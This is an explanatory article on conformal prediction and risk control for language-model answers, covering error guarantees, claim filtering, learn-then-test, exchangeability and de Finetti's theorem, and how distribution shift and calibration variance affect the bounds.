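# Exchangeability and the Confidence–Error Relation: The Assumptions Behind Statistical Guarantees on AI Errors

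## What a guarantee on a model's errors promises

Conformal prediction and the methods that grew out of it are statistical procedures for limiting how often a predictive model is wrong without changing the model itself. A developer collects a few hundred cases with known answers, compares the model's errors on them with some measure of its confidence, and sets a cut-off. The system lets an output through if its confidence is above the cut-off, and otherwise abstains or drops the doubtful part of its reply. This gives the developer a mathematical bound on the error rate for new cases, such as 10%. The bound holds for any model, good or bad, as long as certain assumptions about the data are true.

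*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) traces the idea to Moscow, where Vladimir Vovk, then a student of Andrey Kolmogorov, worked on what makes a finite sequence look random. Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik turned this into a method of prediction between 1996 and 1999. In 2002 Vovk, Harris Papadopoulos and Kostas Proedrou added the variant that most people now use, which sets some data aside to choose the cut-off. Glenn Shafer coined the name "conformal predictor" in December 2003. *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2007) describes the original setting, in which a forecaster predicts a label, learns the true one, adds it to the record and predicts the next. With language models, developers usually follow a simpler procedure, in which they grade one batch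 of answers, set the cut-off and don't update it.

### A system with 199 graded prompts

Suppose a question-answering system built on a language model receives a prompt ("In which year did the Eiffel Tower open?") and produces an answer ("1889"). Someone who knows the truth can grade that answer right or wrong. Before launch, the operators run the system on 199 prompts not used in training and grade every answer. These graded prompts are the calibration set.

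The system also attaches a confidence score to each answer: a number, higher for more confidence, that it computes without access to the grade. There are many ways to get one. The operators can ask the model how sure it is, sample the answer several times and see how often the samples agree, take the average log-probability of the words, or have a second model rate the answer. They then choose an error budget, written α, which is the highest error rate they will accept. Here it is 0.10. What remains is to turn 199 scores and 199 grades into a threshold, the confidence above which the system is allowed to speak. (The odd number keeps the arithmetic round, because the rules count the new prompt as the 200th.)

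What "error" means depends on what the system returns, and there are three common cases.

### A set of candidate answers

If the system can return several candidate answers, such as "1887 or 1889", the natural guarantee is coverage, meaning that the set contains the correct answer on at least 90% of prompts. Split conformal prediction, a variant of conformal prediction from 2002, provides this guarantee in three steps.

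1. For each calibration prompt, compute the confidence score of the correct answer, whether or not the model ranked that answer first.
2. Sort the 199 scores from lowest to highest and take the 20th lowest as the threshold.
3. For a new prompt, score every candidate and return all those that reach the threshold.

Most papers reverse the scale and use a "nonconformity score" that is high when an answer looks wrong. The threshold is then the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest of the n scores, here the 180th of 199, which gives the same cutoff. If the new prompt is exchangeable with the old ones, its correct answer is equally likely to take any of the 200 ranks, so coverage is at least 0.90. Angelopoulos and Bates also show that coverage is at most 1−α+1/(n+1), or 0.905 in the example, when no two scores tie.

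These steps give a valid bound even when the score is poor, but a poor score makes the sets less informative. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even random noise gives valid coverage, though the sets are then too large to be useful.

The method needs a list of candidate answers to score, so it is well suited to multiple-choice questions but poorly suited to free text, where any sentence could be an answer.

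### One answer or none

Most question-answering systems give a single answer, and they can abstain instead of giving a wrong one. Their operators want to limit confident errors, in which the system answers and is wrong. The confident-error rate is the share of all prompts, including those the system abstains on, that receive a wrong answer.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended conformal prediction to errors of this sort. Write R̂(λ) for the average loss on the calibration set at threshold λ, and B for the largest loss a single prompt can cause. Their rule takes the lowest λ at which

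n/(n+1) · R̂(λ) + B/(n+1) ≤ α.

A confident error costs 1 and everything else costs 0, so B is 1 and n · R̂(λ) is just the number of confident errors. With 199 prompts and a budget of 0.10, the rule becomes

(calibration errors + 1) / 200 ≤ 0.10,

which allows at most 19 confident errors. The extra 1 is the new prompt, counted as wrong in advance. The table gives invented counts for the example system, with its seven rows as the only thresholds on offer.

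| Threshold | Prompts answered (of 199) | Answered wrongly | (errors + 1)/200 | Wrong among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 199 | 52 | 0.265 | 26.1% |
| 0.40 | 168 | 33 | 0.170 | 19.6% |
| 0.55 | 141 | 20 | 0.105 | 14.2% |
| 0.57 | 138 | 19 | 0.100 | 13.8% |
| 0.68 | 118 | 12 | 0.065 | 10.2% |
| 0.80 | 90 | 7 | 0.040 | 7.8% |
| 0.90 | 60 | 1 | 0.010 | 1.7% |

The operators set the threshold at 0.57 because at 0.55 there are 20 errors and the sum is just over budget. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that split conformal prediction is the special case of their rule in which the loss is "the correct answer is missing from the set", which is why it also leaves 19 calibration prompts on the wrong side of the cutoff.

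With 199 calibration prompts, the extra 1 makes no difference, since a plain limit of 10% errors would also allow at most 19. With 200 prompts, the plain limit would allow 20 errors, but the corrected rule still allows only 19, because (20 + 1)/(200 + 1) is 10.4%.

*Pause and Reflect* (Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) tested the corrected rule on small open-weight language models, with 200 calibration prompts for each combination of model and benchmark. The model wrote 16 chains of reasoning per prompt, and the confidence score was the weighted share of chains that ended in the winning answer. The paper compares methods side by side for five of the combinations. At a budget of 0.10, their confident-error rates, averaged over 20 random splits, ranged from 0.089 to 0.107 with the correction and from 0.093 to 0.110 without it. Gu and colleagues attribute the 0.107, which is above budget,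 to variation between splits. That is plausible, since averages over 20 calibration sets of this size vary by about half a percentage point.

The rule requires that the loss never increase as the threshold rises. Confident errors meet this requirement because raising the threshold can only turn answers into abstentions. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the guarantee can fail without this monotonicity, and that for some losses the expected loss under their rule comes arbitrarily close to the worst possible value.

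### A response with the doubtful claims removed

A single grade rarely suits a long response, since a model asked for a biography may get the profession right and the birthplace wrong. Withholding the whole text would discard the correct part. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, instead filter such responses claim by claim. Their procedure applies to the 199 prompts as follows.

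1. A language model splits each response into separate claims and gives each claim a confidence score.
2. Graders mark every claim in the calibration responses as supported by a reference or not.
3. For each calibration response, the operators find the lowest threshold that removes every unsupported claim and would still do so if they raised it. This lies just above the score of the response's most confident false claim.
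4. They sort the 199 thresholds and take the 180th lowest.
5. From a new response the system deletes every claim that scores below this threshold, and merges the rest back into running text.

After this, at most 19 calibration responses still contain a false claim. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 0.90, all the claims left in a new response are supported. Errors are counted per response, so one remaining false claim among thirty makes the whole response an error. A response counts as correct if the filter has removed everything in it.

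Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 prompts from each of three datasets. On biographies, only about a quarter of the unfiltered responses were free of unsupported claims. Filtering raised this to about 80% and kept around half of the claims. It also raised the share by about 15 percentage points on questions typed into Google, where it removed a quarter of the claims, and by about 15 points on mathematics, where it removed a tenth. They scored confidence in each claim by counting how often it reappeared in five new responses to the same prompt. When one prompt asked about a John Estes, GPT-4 listed four people of that name, and the filter kept only the blues guitarist Sleepy John Estes, with his years of birth and death. Fifty prompts per dataset is a very small sample. For the percentages above, Mohri and Hashimoto left out one prompt at a time and set the threshold on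 the other 49. In a separate check, they split each dataset in half at random 1,000 times, set the threshold on one half and measured factuality on the other. Average factuality was close to the target.

The guarantee depends as much on the grader as on the model. Mohri and Hashimoto used four labels (factual, subjective, unverifiable, false) and counted the first two as supported. They state that the theorem works for any yes-or-no judgment of support, whether it comes from a domain expert or an automated fact-checker. Operators therefore bound the rate of responses their grader would fail, and a lenient grader makes the guarantee easier to obtain but less meaningful.

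A weaker promise is also possible, such as that at least 80% of the remaining claims are supported. The loss for this promise is no longer monotone, because deleting a true claim lowers the supported share. Mohri and Hashimoto handle this with the clause in step 3, which requires a threshold to stay safe when the operators raise it. Angelopoulos and colleagues had a general form of the same device, which assigns each prompt, at every threshold, the worst loss it would cause there or at any stricter one. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this with a gentler method that smooths the average loss instead of each prompt's loss. That method avoids raising every prompt's loss to its worst case, but its guarantee is only asymptotic, so it gives no exact guarantee for a calibration set of 199. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that monotonicity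 controls the error by making the choice of threshold stable, meaning that leaving one case out of the choice does no harm. A loss that is not monotone may therefore still be safe if something else keeps the threshold stable.

### Wrong among all prompts, wrong among answers

The risk-control rule does not promise that nine answers in ten are right, although people will probably read "error rate below 10%" that way. At the threshold of 0.57, the example system answers 138 calibration prompts and gets 19 wrong, so its selective error rate, the share of answered prompts that are wrong, is 13.8%. This rate equals the confident-error rate divided by the answer rate, so it is higher than the confident-error rate unless the system answers every prompt.

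Models with the same confident-error rate can differ widely in the share of their answers that are wrong. In the experiments of Gu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B on the hardest problems of the MATH benchmark and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on grade-school arithmetic both had a confident-error rate of 0.094 under the same budget of 0.10. The DeepSeek model answered 95% of its prompts and got about 10% of those wrong. Qwen3-8B answered 55% and got 16.8% of those wrong.

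Which rate to control depends on whom the errors affect. If a human clerk handles abstentions and the operator worries about the total number of false answers the system gives, it makes sense to control the confident-error rate. Users who see only the answers and act on them care about the selective rate. Operators should not advertise a guarantee on the confident-error rate to these users, especially since a system can meet that guarantee by never answering.

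The selective rate is also harder to guarantee because it is not monotonic in the threshold. If raising the threshold removes twenty correct answers and no wrong ones, the rate rises from 19 in 138 (13.8%) to 19 in 118 (16.1%). Angelopoulos and Bates therefore use another method, which provides a different kind of guarantee.

### On average, or for the calibration set in hand

The coverage, risk-control and claim-filtering guarantees are all marginal, which means they hold on average over the draw of both the calibration set and the new prompt. If the operators repeated the process many times, with 199 fresh prompts and a new threshold each time, the confident-error rate averaged over the repetitions would be at most 0.10. The one threshold they deploy might have a true rate of 0.08 or 0.12. Shafer and Vovk explain this with Jerzy Neyman's notion of confidence from the 1930s, in which the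 95% describes the procedure before any data arrive. Someone who offers odds of 19 to 1 on that basis may well want to withdraw the offer after seeing the data. A 95% prediction set can even be empty, in which case it is certainly wrong.

Operators who will calibrate only once may prefer a guarantee about that one calibration. This requires a second number, δ, the risk of drawing a misleading calibration set. If δ is 0.05, the guarantee is that, with probability at least 95% over the draw of the calibration set, the chosen threshold has a true error rate of at most 0.10. That rate is still an average over new prompts, but no longer over the thresholds that other calibration sets would have produced.

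*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) reaches this guarantee through hypothesis tests. The operators fix a list of thresholds in advance. For each one, they test the hypothesis that its true error rate is above 0.10 by computing a p-value, which bounds the chance of seeing so few calibration errors if that hypothesis were true. They keep the thresholds for which they can reject it. Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that one with too high an error rate passes by chance, so the procedure needs a correction. The operators can either test each threshold at δ divided by the number of thresholds, or start at the strictest threshold and work down, testing each at the full δ and stopping at the first failure.

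In the example, the working-down version gives a threshold of 0.68, at which the system makes 12 confident errors on the calibration set of 199. If the true rate of such errors were 0.10, the chance of 12 or fewer would be 3.4%. The chance of 13 or fewer would be 5.9%, which exceeds the 5% limit. Requiring 95% assurance instead of an average guarantee therefore reduces the errors allowed from 19 to 12 and the answers given from 138 to 118.

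Learn-then-test does not need monotonicity, so it can also handle the selective error rate, by counting only the prompts that the system answers. This guarantee is much harder to obtain. At a threshold of 0.90, the example system gets 1 wrong out of 60, which passes with a p-value of 1.4%. At 0.80 it gets 7 wrong out of 90, a p-value of 31%, and the search stops. The operators can say with 95% confidence that at least nine in ten answers are right, but only for a system that abstains on 70% of prompts. A bigger calibration set would help. With fewer than 29 answered prompts, no threshold can pass even with no errors, because 0.9 to the power of 28 is above 0.05.

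*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes an earlier method meant to give the same guarantee. It finds the threshold by binary search and divides δ among the steps of the search. The paper tests the method on image classifiers, with far more data than a few hundred prompts. On CIFAR-10, with about 5,000 labelled examples for choosing the threshold, a target error rate of 1% and δ = 0.001, the classifier answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. (The paper calls the answer rate "coverage", which is different from coverage of a candidate set.) Both this method and learn-then-test assume that prompts are independent draws from one distribution, a slightly stronger assumption than the marginal guarantees need.

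### Two meanings of "calibrated"

Forecasters call a probability calibrated when it matches the observed frequency. For example, it should rain on about 80% of the days with a stated 80% chance of rain. People apply the same standard to language models, whose answers with a stated confidence of 0.8 should be right 80% of the time. In conformal prediction, calibrating a system instead means choosing its threshold on a set of graded cases, and the scores need not be probabilities.

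The two properties are independent. If the operators halve every confidence score in the example, the scores no longer match any frequencies, but the threshold moves from 0.57 to 0.285 and the system answers the same 138 prompts. Geifman and El-Yaniv note that a good score for their method only has to rank answers. Conversely, a score of 0.74 on every prompt would match the frequencies almost perfectly, because the example system is right on 147 of 199 prompts. But no threshold could then separate the right answers from the 52 wrong ones, so the operators could meet their budget only by having the system abstain on every prompt.

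### What has to be true

Behind the figure of 0.10 stand these assumptions, some of them needed for the bound itself and others for the bound to be of any use:

- The new prompts and the calibration prompts are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability does not change when somebody reorders them.
- An average over prompts and calibration sets is what the operator cares about, or the operator has paid for the stronger promise with δ.
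- Confidence goes with correctness, so that right answers clear the threshold more often than wrong ones, and does so among new prompts as it did in the calibration set.
- The mix of prompts, and the correct answer to each, stay as they were at calibration.
- The model, its instructions, the confidence score and the grading standard stay the same too.
- Prompts do not depend on one another or on the system's earlier answers, and nobody has reused the calibration set to tune the system.
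- The loss is bounded and can only fall as the threshold rises, or the method is one that can do without this.

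## Exchangeability and why the guarantee follows from it

Every guarantee in the previous section compares a new prompt with the calibration prompts, and the comparison is fair only if the new prompt could just as well have been one of them. Exchangeability is the exact form of this condition. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, call random quantities Z₁, …, Zₙ exchangeable if, for every permutation σ of the indices,

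(Z₁, …, Zₙ) has the same joint distribution as (Z_σ(1), …, Z_σ(n)).

Exchangeability means that any list of values is as probable as the same values in any other order. This is a property of the process that produces the list. Nobody can confirm it by inspecting one list of 199 graded prompts, because it also concerns the other lists the process could have produced.

### Exchangeable but not independent

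A stronger and more familiar assumption is that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every item comes from the same distribution and no item gives information about another. Such data are always exchangeable, but exchangeability also allows some dependence between items.

Cards drawn from a shuffled deck are exchangeable but not independent. The first card is an ace with probability 1/13, and so is the second, but if the first card is an ace, the probability for the second falls to 3/51, or 1/17. Order doesn't affect the probability, so "ace, then king" and "king, then ace" both have probability 4/52 × 4/51. Drawing without replacement is a common source of exchangeable data.

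Exchangeable data can even come from a process that changes as it goes along. In Pólya's urn, which Angelopoulos and colleagues set as an exercise, someone draws a marble, puts it back and adds more of the same colour. Suppose the urn starts with one white and one black marble, and one marble is added after each draw. An early white then makes later whites more likely, but "white, white, black" has probability 1/12, and so do the other two orders of two whites and a black.

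Entries can be identically distributed without being exchangeable. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, writes the result down twice, then tosses again and writes that result once. Each of the three entries is heads with probability 1/2, but "heads, heads, tails" has probability 1/4 and "heads, tails, heads" is impossible. A log kept in order of arrival is also not exchangeable if users often resend a question straight away. Shuffling the log makes it exchangeable, but its entries remain dependent. Hutter (2022), in *Testing Independence of Exchangeable Random Variables*, gives the example of text scraped from the internet, which contains many duplicates.

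### De Finetti's theorem

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti began to study exchangeability in 1929, and his best-known result connects it with independence. It says that every infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if somebody had first picked a distribution at random and then drawn every item independently from it. For a sequence of grades, each right or wrong, *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) gives the formula. The probability of a particular run of n grades, s of them right, is

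∫ θ^s (1−θ)^(n−s) dF(θ),

where θ is the long-run share of right answers and F describes the uncertainty about it.

Suppose a model's accuracy is either 0.6 or 0.9, with equal probability. Its first answer is right with probability 0.75. If that answer is right, the probability that the second is right rises to 0.78, because the higher accuracy is now more likely. Someone who knew the accuracy would treat the two results as independent. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, stress that the observations do not physically influence one another and are dependent only in the sense that each gives information about the rest.

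De Finetti first proved the theorem for two-valued data, and Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage published the best-known general version in 1955. The theorem requires a sequence that could go on forever. It fails for cards dealt from a deck, because drawing one ace makes the next less likely, which never happens in a mixture of independent sequences. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman showed in 1980 that a finite sequence is still approximately such a mixture if it is a small part of a much longer exchangeable one.

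This also resolves an apparent contradiction. According to *Testing exchangeability by pairwise betting* (2023), nobody can tell from a single sequence whether the data are i.i.d. or merely exchangeable. Hutter, however, constructs tests that reject independence for some exchangeable data. If an exchangeable sequence could continue forever, any single run would look like independent draws from one randomly chosen distribution, so no test could detect the difference. The difference can show when the data come from a finite collection. For example, a deck dealt to the end contains every card exactly once, which 52 independent draws would practically never produce.

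The coverage guarantee requires only that 199 calibration prompts and one new prompt be exchangeable, so it does not depend on de Finetti's theorem. The theorem shows that anyone who calls a source of prompts exchangeable indefinitely is assuming that the prompts come from one mix, possibly unknown, that never changes.

### A fact about prompts or a judgement about them

As Fortini and Petrone explain, de Finetti took exchangeability to express what a person knows, not a physical property of a sequence. In their example, someone draws balls from an urn with an unknown mix of two colours and judges that the order of the draws is uninformative. By the theorem, this person's probabilities are the same as if somebody had picked the mix at random, even though the mix was fixed all along. *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (2016) notes that de Finetti did not consider exchangeability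 a postulate of rationality, and that judging a sequence exchangeable presupposes knowledge of the situation, so ignorance alone does not justify it.

According to *Constructive Probability, Foundations and Numerical Analysis for mathematical finance and machine learning* (2026), anyone who makes a judgement of exchangeability must also expect the observed frequencies to converge, so the subjective reading does not let people believe whatever suits them. On this account, the advantage of the subjective reading is that it makes the assumption behind that expectation visible.

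*Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) instead treats exchangeability as a hypothesis that data can contradict. *Betting on Moments* (2026) describes tests of this kind as a game in which a gambler bets against exchangeability as the observations arrive. If the hypothesis is true, she is unlikely to become rich, so a large enough fortune is a reason to reject it.

The dispute matters to operators because it determines what the figure of 0.90 means. If exchangeability is their own judgement, 0.90 is how confident they should be, and a user who judges the prompts differently has no reason to share that confidence. If it is a fact about how the prompts arise, 0.90 is a frequency that anyone could check by repeating the calibration many times. The two readings agree when the operators do the sampling themselves. If they draw 200 prompts at random from a fixed pool and treat the last as new, the random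 draw guarantees that the order is uninformative. In other cases they have to judge whether the prompts are exchangeable, and a test may show that they are wrong but cannot prove that they are right.

### From exchangeable scores to coverage of 0.90

The coverage guarantee assumes that the data are exchangeable and that the algorithm treats all data points symmetrically (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022, *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*). In the example system, the threshold is the 20th lowest of the 199 calibration scores, which is also the 180th highest. The proof below assumes for now that no two scores are equal.

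1. The 199 calibration prompts and the new prompt, each paired with its correct answer, are exchangeable. This is the premise about the data.
2. The same score function applies to all 200 pairs and ignores their order. This is the premise about symmetry. Reordering the pairs therefore only reorders the scores, and the 200 scores are exchangeable too.
3. Suppose someone sees the 200 scores in a bag, without knowing which belongs to the new prompt. All 200! orders are equally likely, and any given score comes last in 199! of them. Each score therefore has a probability of 199!/200!, or 1/200, of being the new one.
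4. The new score's rank is thus uniform between 1 and 200. With probability 180/200, or 0.90, it is among the 180 highest.
5. The operators have only the 199 calibration scores, but these are enough. The new score is among the 180 highest of all 200 exactly when at most 179 calibration scores exceed it, which means that it reaches the 180th highest calibration score. That score is the threshold.

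The candidate set contains every answer that reaches the threshold, so it contains the correct one with probability 0.90. The last step is also why the rule counts to ⌈0.90 × 200⌉ rather than 90% of 199. With fewer than nine calibration prompts, the required rank would exceed the number of scores, and the system would have to return every possible answer.

The argument is older than conformal prediction. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) notes that classical rank tests also rely on exchangeability. Angelopoulos and colleagues also prove the guarantee with a permutation test, a method that Edwin Pitman formalised in 1937. For each candidate answer, the test checks whether the new prompt with that answer would be an outlier among the calibration prompts. The p-value is the number of calibration scores no higher than the candidate's, plus 1, all divided by 200. If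 11 calibration scores are no higher than the score of "1887", its p-value is 12/200, or 0.06. That is within the budget of 0.10, so "1887" is excluded. A candidate with 83 such scores has a p-value of 0.42 and is kept.

The limit on confident errors follows from similar reasoning. Consider the lowest threshold at which at most 20 of all 200 prompts, including the new one, receive a confident wrong answer. This threshold depends only on the contents of the bag, so the new prompt is one of those errors with probability at most 20/200. The operators cannot compute this threshold because they do not know the new prompt's grade. But their rule allows at most 19 errors among the other 199 prompts, and the new prompt can add only one more, so their threshold also gives at most 20 errors among the 200. Their threshold is therefore at least as high as the lowest one that does so. Raising a threshold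 can never add a confident error, so the 20/200 limit holds for their threshold too. This last step requires that the loss not increase with the threshold.

### Treating all points alike

Symmetry matters most when the score function is learned from data. Suppose the operators train a confidence scorer on the 199 calibration prompts and then set the threshold on the same prompts. The scorer was trained on their grades but not on the new prompt's, so its scores for them will probably look better than its score for an equally hard new prompt. The new score is therefore not equally likely to take every rank, even if the prompts are exchangeable.

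There are two ways to avoid this. Full conformal prediction, the original method, adds the new prompt to the training data with each possible answer in turn and retrains the model each time. The training procedure must ignore the order of the data, as *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains. So much retraining is hardly practical for a large language model. Split conformal prediction fixes the score function beforehand on separate data, so the function does not depend on the calibration prompts and treats them and the new prompt alike.

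Angelopoulos and colleagues state that when separate data are used for calibration, the calibration prompts and the new prompt must be exchangeable given the data that trained the model. It is sufficient for the training data to be independent of both. If the model was exposed to the calibration prompts elsewhere, it is not enough that the operators never used them for training.

### Equal scores

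Ties are common in language-model scores. If the score is the share of ten sampled answers that agree, it can take only 11 values, so many of the 199 prompts must have the same score. The rank is then no longer uniform, but Angelopoulos and colleagues and *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) both show that the lower bound of 0.90 still holds. It holds because the set includes answers whose scores equal the threshold, so a tie can only add answers to the set.

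A programmer who writes "greater than" instead of "greater than or equal to" loses this protection. Suppose 12 calibration scores are below 0.3 and another 15 are exactly 0.3, so the 20th lowest is 0.3. A system that includes ties leaves out 12 of the 199 correct answers, for coverage of about 94%. With a strict inequality, it leaves out 27, and coverage falls to about 86%.

Operators who find 94% coverage wasteful can break ties at random. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) does this with uniform noise, which makes the ranks uniform again. Coverage in the example is then exactly 0.90, but the same prompt may get different candidate sets on different runs.

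### Why the model's quality does not matter

The proof uses only the position of one score among 200. Exchangeability determines the probability of each position whatever the scores measure, so the proof needs no assumption about how often the model is right or about the shape of the scores' distribution. Angelopoulos and colleagues contrast this lack of assumptions about the distribution with much of nonparametric statistics, which usually assumes some smoothness, and emphasise that the result holds for any number of calibration points.

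A bad model instead makes the prediction sets larger and therefore less useful. If the scores are purely random, for example, each option of a four-option question, right or wrong, enters the set with probability 0.90, so the set contains 3.6 options on average.

### What has to be exchangeable in a language model

The coverage proof uses only the scores, so only the scores have to be exchangeable. Applying one fixed function to exchangeable data always gives exchangeable scores, but exchangeable scores can also come from data that are not exchangeable. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* gives the example of a constant function, whose values are exchangeable whatever the data. Some changes in the prompts therefore don't affect coverage. For example, coverage stays the same if users start typing everything in lower case and neither the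 answers nor the scores change. Barber and colleagues make a similar point about features that a model ignores.

For a system that answers or abstains, the pairs of score and grade have to be exchangeable, not just the scores, because a confident error is a wrong answer with a score above the threshold. If more of the high-scoring answers are wrong but the distribution of scores stays the same, the error rate rises and monitoring only the scores will not reveal it.

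To defend the assumption in practice, operators have to examine the whole process that produces these pairs. A prompt goes to a particular version of a model, together with standing instructions, sampling settings and perhaps retrieved documents. The model writes an answer, a scoring method assigns a confidence score, and a grader decides whether the answer is right. New prompts have to go through the same process, so changing the settings can invalidate the guarantee even if the prompts stay the same. Randomness doesn't violate exchangeability if it works the same way each time, so a model that samples its words can give different answers to the same prompt.

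The grader is part of the chain even if nobody ever grades the new answer. In that case, the guarantee is about the grade the answer would have received. Suppose a lenient grader marks the first 100 calibration answers and a strict one marks the other 99. If the strict grader's standard applies to new answers, the grades are not exchangeable. Assigning answers to the two graders at random would make the grades exchangeable, but the guarantee would then be about the grade from a grader picked at random in the same proportions.

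The order of the prompts can also matter if the operators run all 199 calibration prompts in one long chat. The model's later answers may then depend on the earlier prompts, whereas a new user starts with an empty chat. Running each calibration prompt in a separate chat avoids this.

The survey *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024) calls exchangeability unrealistic in many language applications because it is incompatible with the conditional nature of most text generation. This objection is serious when each data point is a single word, since a model chooses each word based on the ones before it, but much weaker when each data point is a whole prompt with its answer. The words within an answer can then depend on their order, provided that the order of the prompts does not matter.

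### Last month's log

Suppose the operators pick 398 prompts at random from the September log and grade the answers. They use a random half for calibration and the other half as a test. Both halves are drawn without replacement from one pool, so exchangeability holds by construction. The confident-error rate on the test half will be at most 0.10 on average over such splits, however much the traffic changed during the month.

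But this does not extend to October. Suppose that, at the chosen threshold, the system made confident errors on 6% of prompts in the first week of September, then 8%, 12% and 14% in the next three weeks. With equal traffic each week, the average is 10%, and the rate in the random test half will be roughly the same. October, however, may well begin at 14% or more. The premise about the data fails because the October prompt was never in the pool. A split by date would have revealed the trend, but a random split mixes the weeks together and obscures it.

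It may still be reasonable to rely on September's data for October. According to *Six Statistical Senses*, someone who believes that the future is exchangeable with the past can use the past to learn about the future. The operators ensured exchangeability within the September log by sampling at random, but they have to assume that October's data are exchangeable with September's.

The published experiments by Gu and colleagues and by Mohri and Hashimoto also divided the data at random. Their error rates were close to the target, which shows that the methods work when exchangeability holds, but not that exchangeability holds for a deployed system.

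### A benchmark that stands in for live traffic

Operators without a log may calibrate on a public benchmark, such as 199 exam questions, and then apply the threshold to whatever users ask. The exam questions may be exchangeable with one another, but a live prompt comes from a different distribution, so it is not exchangeable with them. If a reader could pick the live prompt out of a shuffled pile of all 200 more often than one time in 200, the prompts are not exchangeable. As with the lower-case prompts, the difference matters only if it also affects the scores or the grades.

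Barber and colleagues prove that coverage drops by a limited amount when the two sources differ only slightly, but the operators would need some idea of how large the difference is. Without further assumptions, they cannot know in advance whether coverage will be too low or too high.

The model may also have seen the benchmark's questions and answers in training. If so, the benchmark questions and the live prompt are not exchangeable given the training data, even if they are alike in topic and difficulty. The model's accuracy on memorised answers is a poor guide to its accuracy on new answers given with the same confidence, and shuffling the benchmark does not change this.

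### A calibration set of difficult prompts

Some operators might calibrate on difficult prompts, expecting a system that meets its error budget there to do better on ordinary ones. This also breaks exchangeability, because they selected the calibration prompts for a property that new prompts may not have. Whether the system still stays within its budget on new prompts depends on what "difficult" means.

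Calibrating on difficult prompts is often conservative for candidate sets, because correct answers to such prompts tend to have low scores, which lowers the threshold and makes the sets larger. For confident errors, however, it can make the error rate look lower than it is in live use. Suppose the operators pick 199 prompts on which the model gave hesitant answers. It gets 80 of them wrong, but 61 of these wrong answers have a confidence below 0.50. A threshold of 0.50 therefore leaves 19 confident errors, just within the budget. Live users also ask about popular misconceptions, which the model repeats with a confidence of 0.90. The calibration set contains no such prompts, because the model's answers to them are not hesitant. If they make up 12% of the traffic, the confident-error rate is at least 12%.

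Selection is harmless if the operators can apply the same criterion to new prompts. They could calibrate on a random sample of prompts with more than 100 words and use the threshold only for prompts of that length. The guarantee would then hold for these prompts, provided they remain exchangeable. The operators cannot apply the criterion "prompts that the model gets wrong" to new prompts, because the system has to decide whether to give an answer before anyone knows its grade.

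## What the guarantee averages over

When new prompts are exchangeable with the calibration prompts, the confident-error rate is at most 10% on average. The guarantee averages over both calibration sets and prompts, so a system can still have a rate of 13% after an unlucky calibration, or answer half of the prompts on one topic wrongly. Operators need to know how much the rate varies when nothing has gone wrong before they can call a high rate a failure.

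### The true error rate after one calibration

The threshold chosen on the 199 calibration prompts has a true confident-error rate R, the rate over an endless supply of new prompts from the same source. We can find how R varies from one calibration set to another if we assume that the prompts are independent draws from one source, no two scores tie, and any number can serve as the threshold.

1. The rule allows 19 confident errors. The operators can therefore lower the threshold until it reaches the 20th most confident wrong answer in the calibration set. In the example, this answer has a score between 0.55 and 0.57.
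2. Take any rate p, and let t be the threshold with a true rate of exactly p. If at most 19 calibration prompts have wrong answers scoring above t, the rule permits t and goes lower still, so R is greater than p. If there are 20 or more, the rule stops at or above t, and R is at most p.
3. Each calibration prompt is a confident error at t with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that R exceeds p is therefore the probability of at most 19 errors in 199 tries:

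P(R > p) = Σ C(199, k) · p^k · (1−p)^(199−k), summed from k = 0 to 19.

This is the upper tail of a Beta(20, 180) distribution, which has mean 20/200 = 0.10 and standard deviation √(0.10 × 0.90 / 201) ≈ 0.021. In general, allowing k errors among n calibration prompts gives a Beta(k+1, n−k) distribution.

The formula doesn't depend on the model, the topic or the quality of the confidence score. It also holds for any infinite exchangeable sequence of prompts. By de Finetti's theorem, such prompts behave like independent draws from one unknown distribution, and the result is the same for every distribution.

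The true rate is above 0.10 in about 47% of calibrations, above 0.12 in 17%, and above 0.137 in 5%. In another 5%, it is below 0.068. Suppose a supplier calibrates the same system separately for 40 customers, with 199 fresh prompts each. About 19 customers will get a system whose true rate exceeds the budget of 0.10, and about seven of those will have a rate above 0.12. The average over all 40 will be close to 0.10.

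The distribution holds under two conditions. First, there must be enough wrong answers to reach the limit, as there are in the example, where the model gets 52 of 199 wrong. A model that errs on only 6% of prompts will usually be allowed to answer everything, and R is then 6%. Second, the scores must be fine-grained. If many wrong answers share a score, the threshold must exclude all of them or none, and the true rate may be well below the budget.

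The same distribution describes how often a candidate set misses the correct answer and how often a filtered response keeps a false claim. Mohri and Hashimoto tested claim filtering on random halves of their data, setting each threshold using only 25 calibration prompts. At a budget of 0.10, the true error rate after one such calibration has a standard deviation of about five percentage points. Their average across splits could therefore be close to the target even if the rates in many of the splits were far from it.

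### Adding the noise of a test set

Nobody observes R directly. Operators grade some number m of test prompts, and the share they find wrong varies around R. The two sources of variation add up:

variance of the observed rate = variance of R + (average of R(1−R)) / m.

With 199 calibration prompts and a budget of 0.10, this gives the following.

| Test prompts | Standard deviation of the observed rate |
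|---|---|
| 50 | 4.7 points |
| 100 | 3.7 points |
| 200 | 3.0 points |
| 1,000 | 2.3 points |
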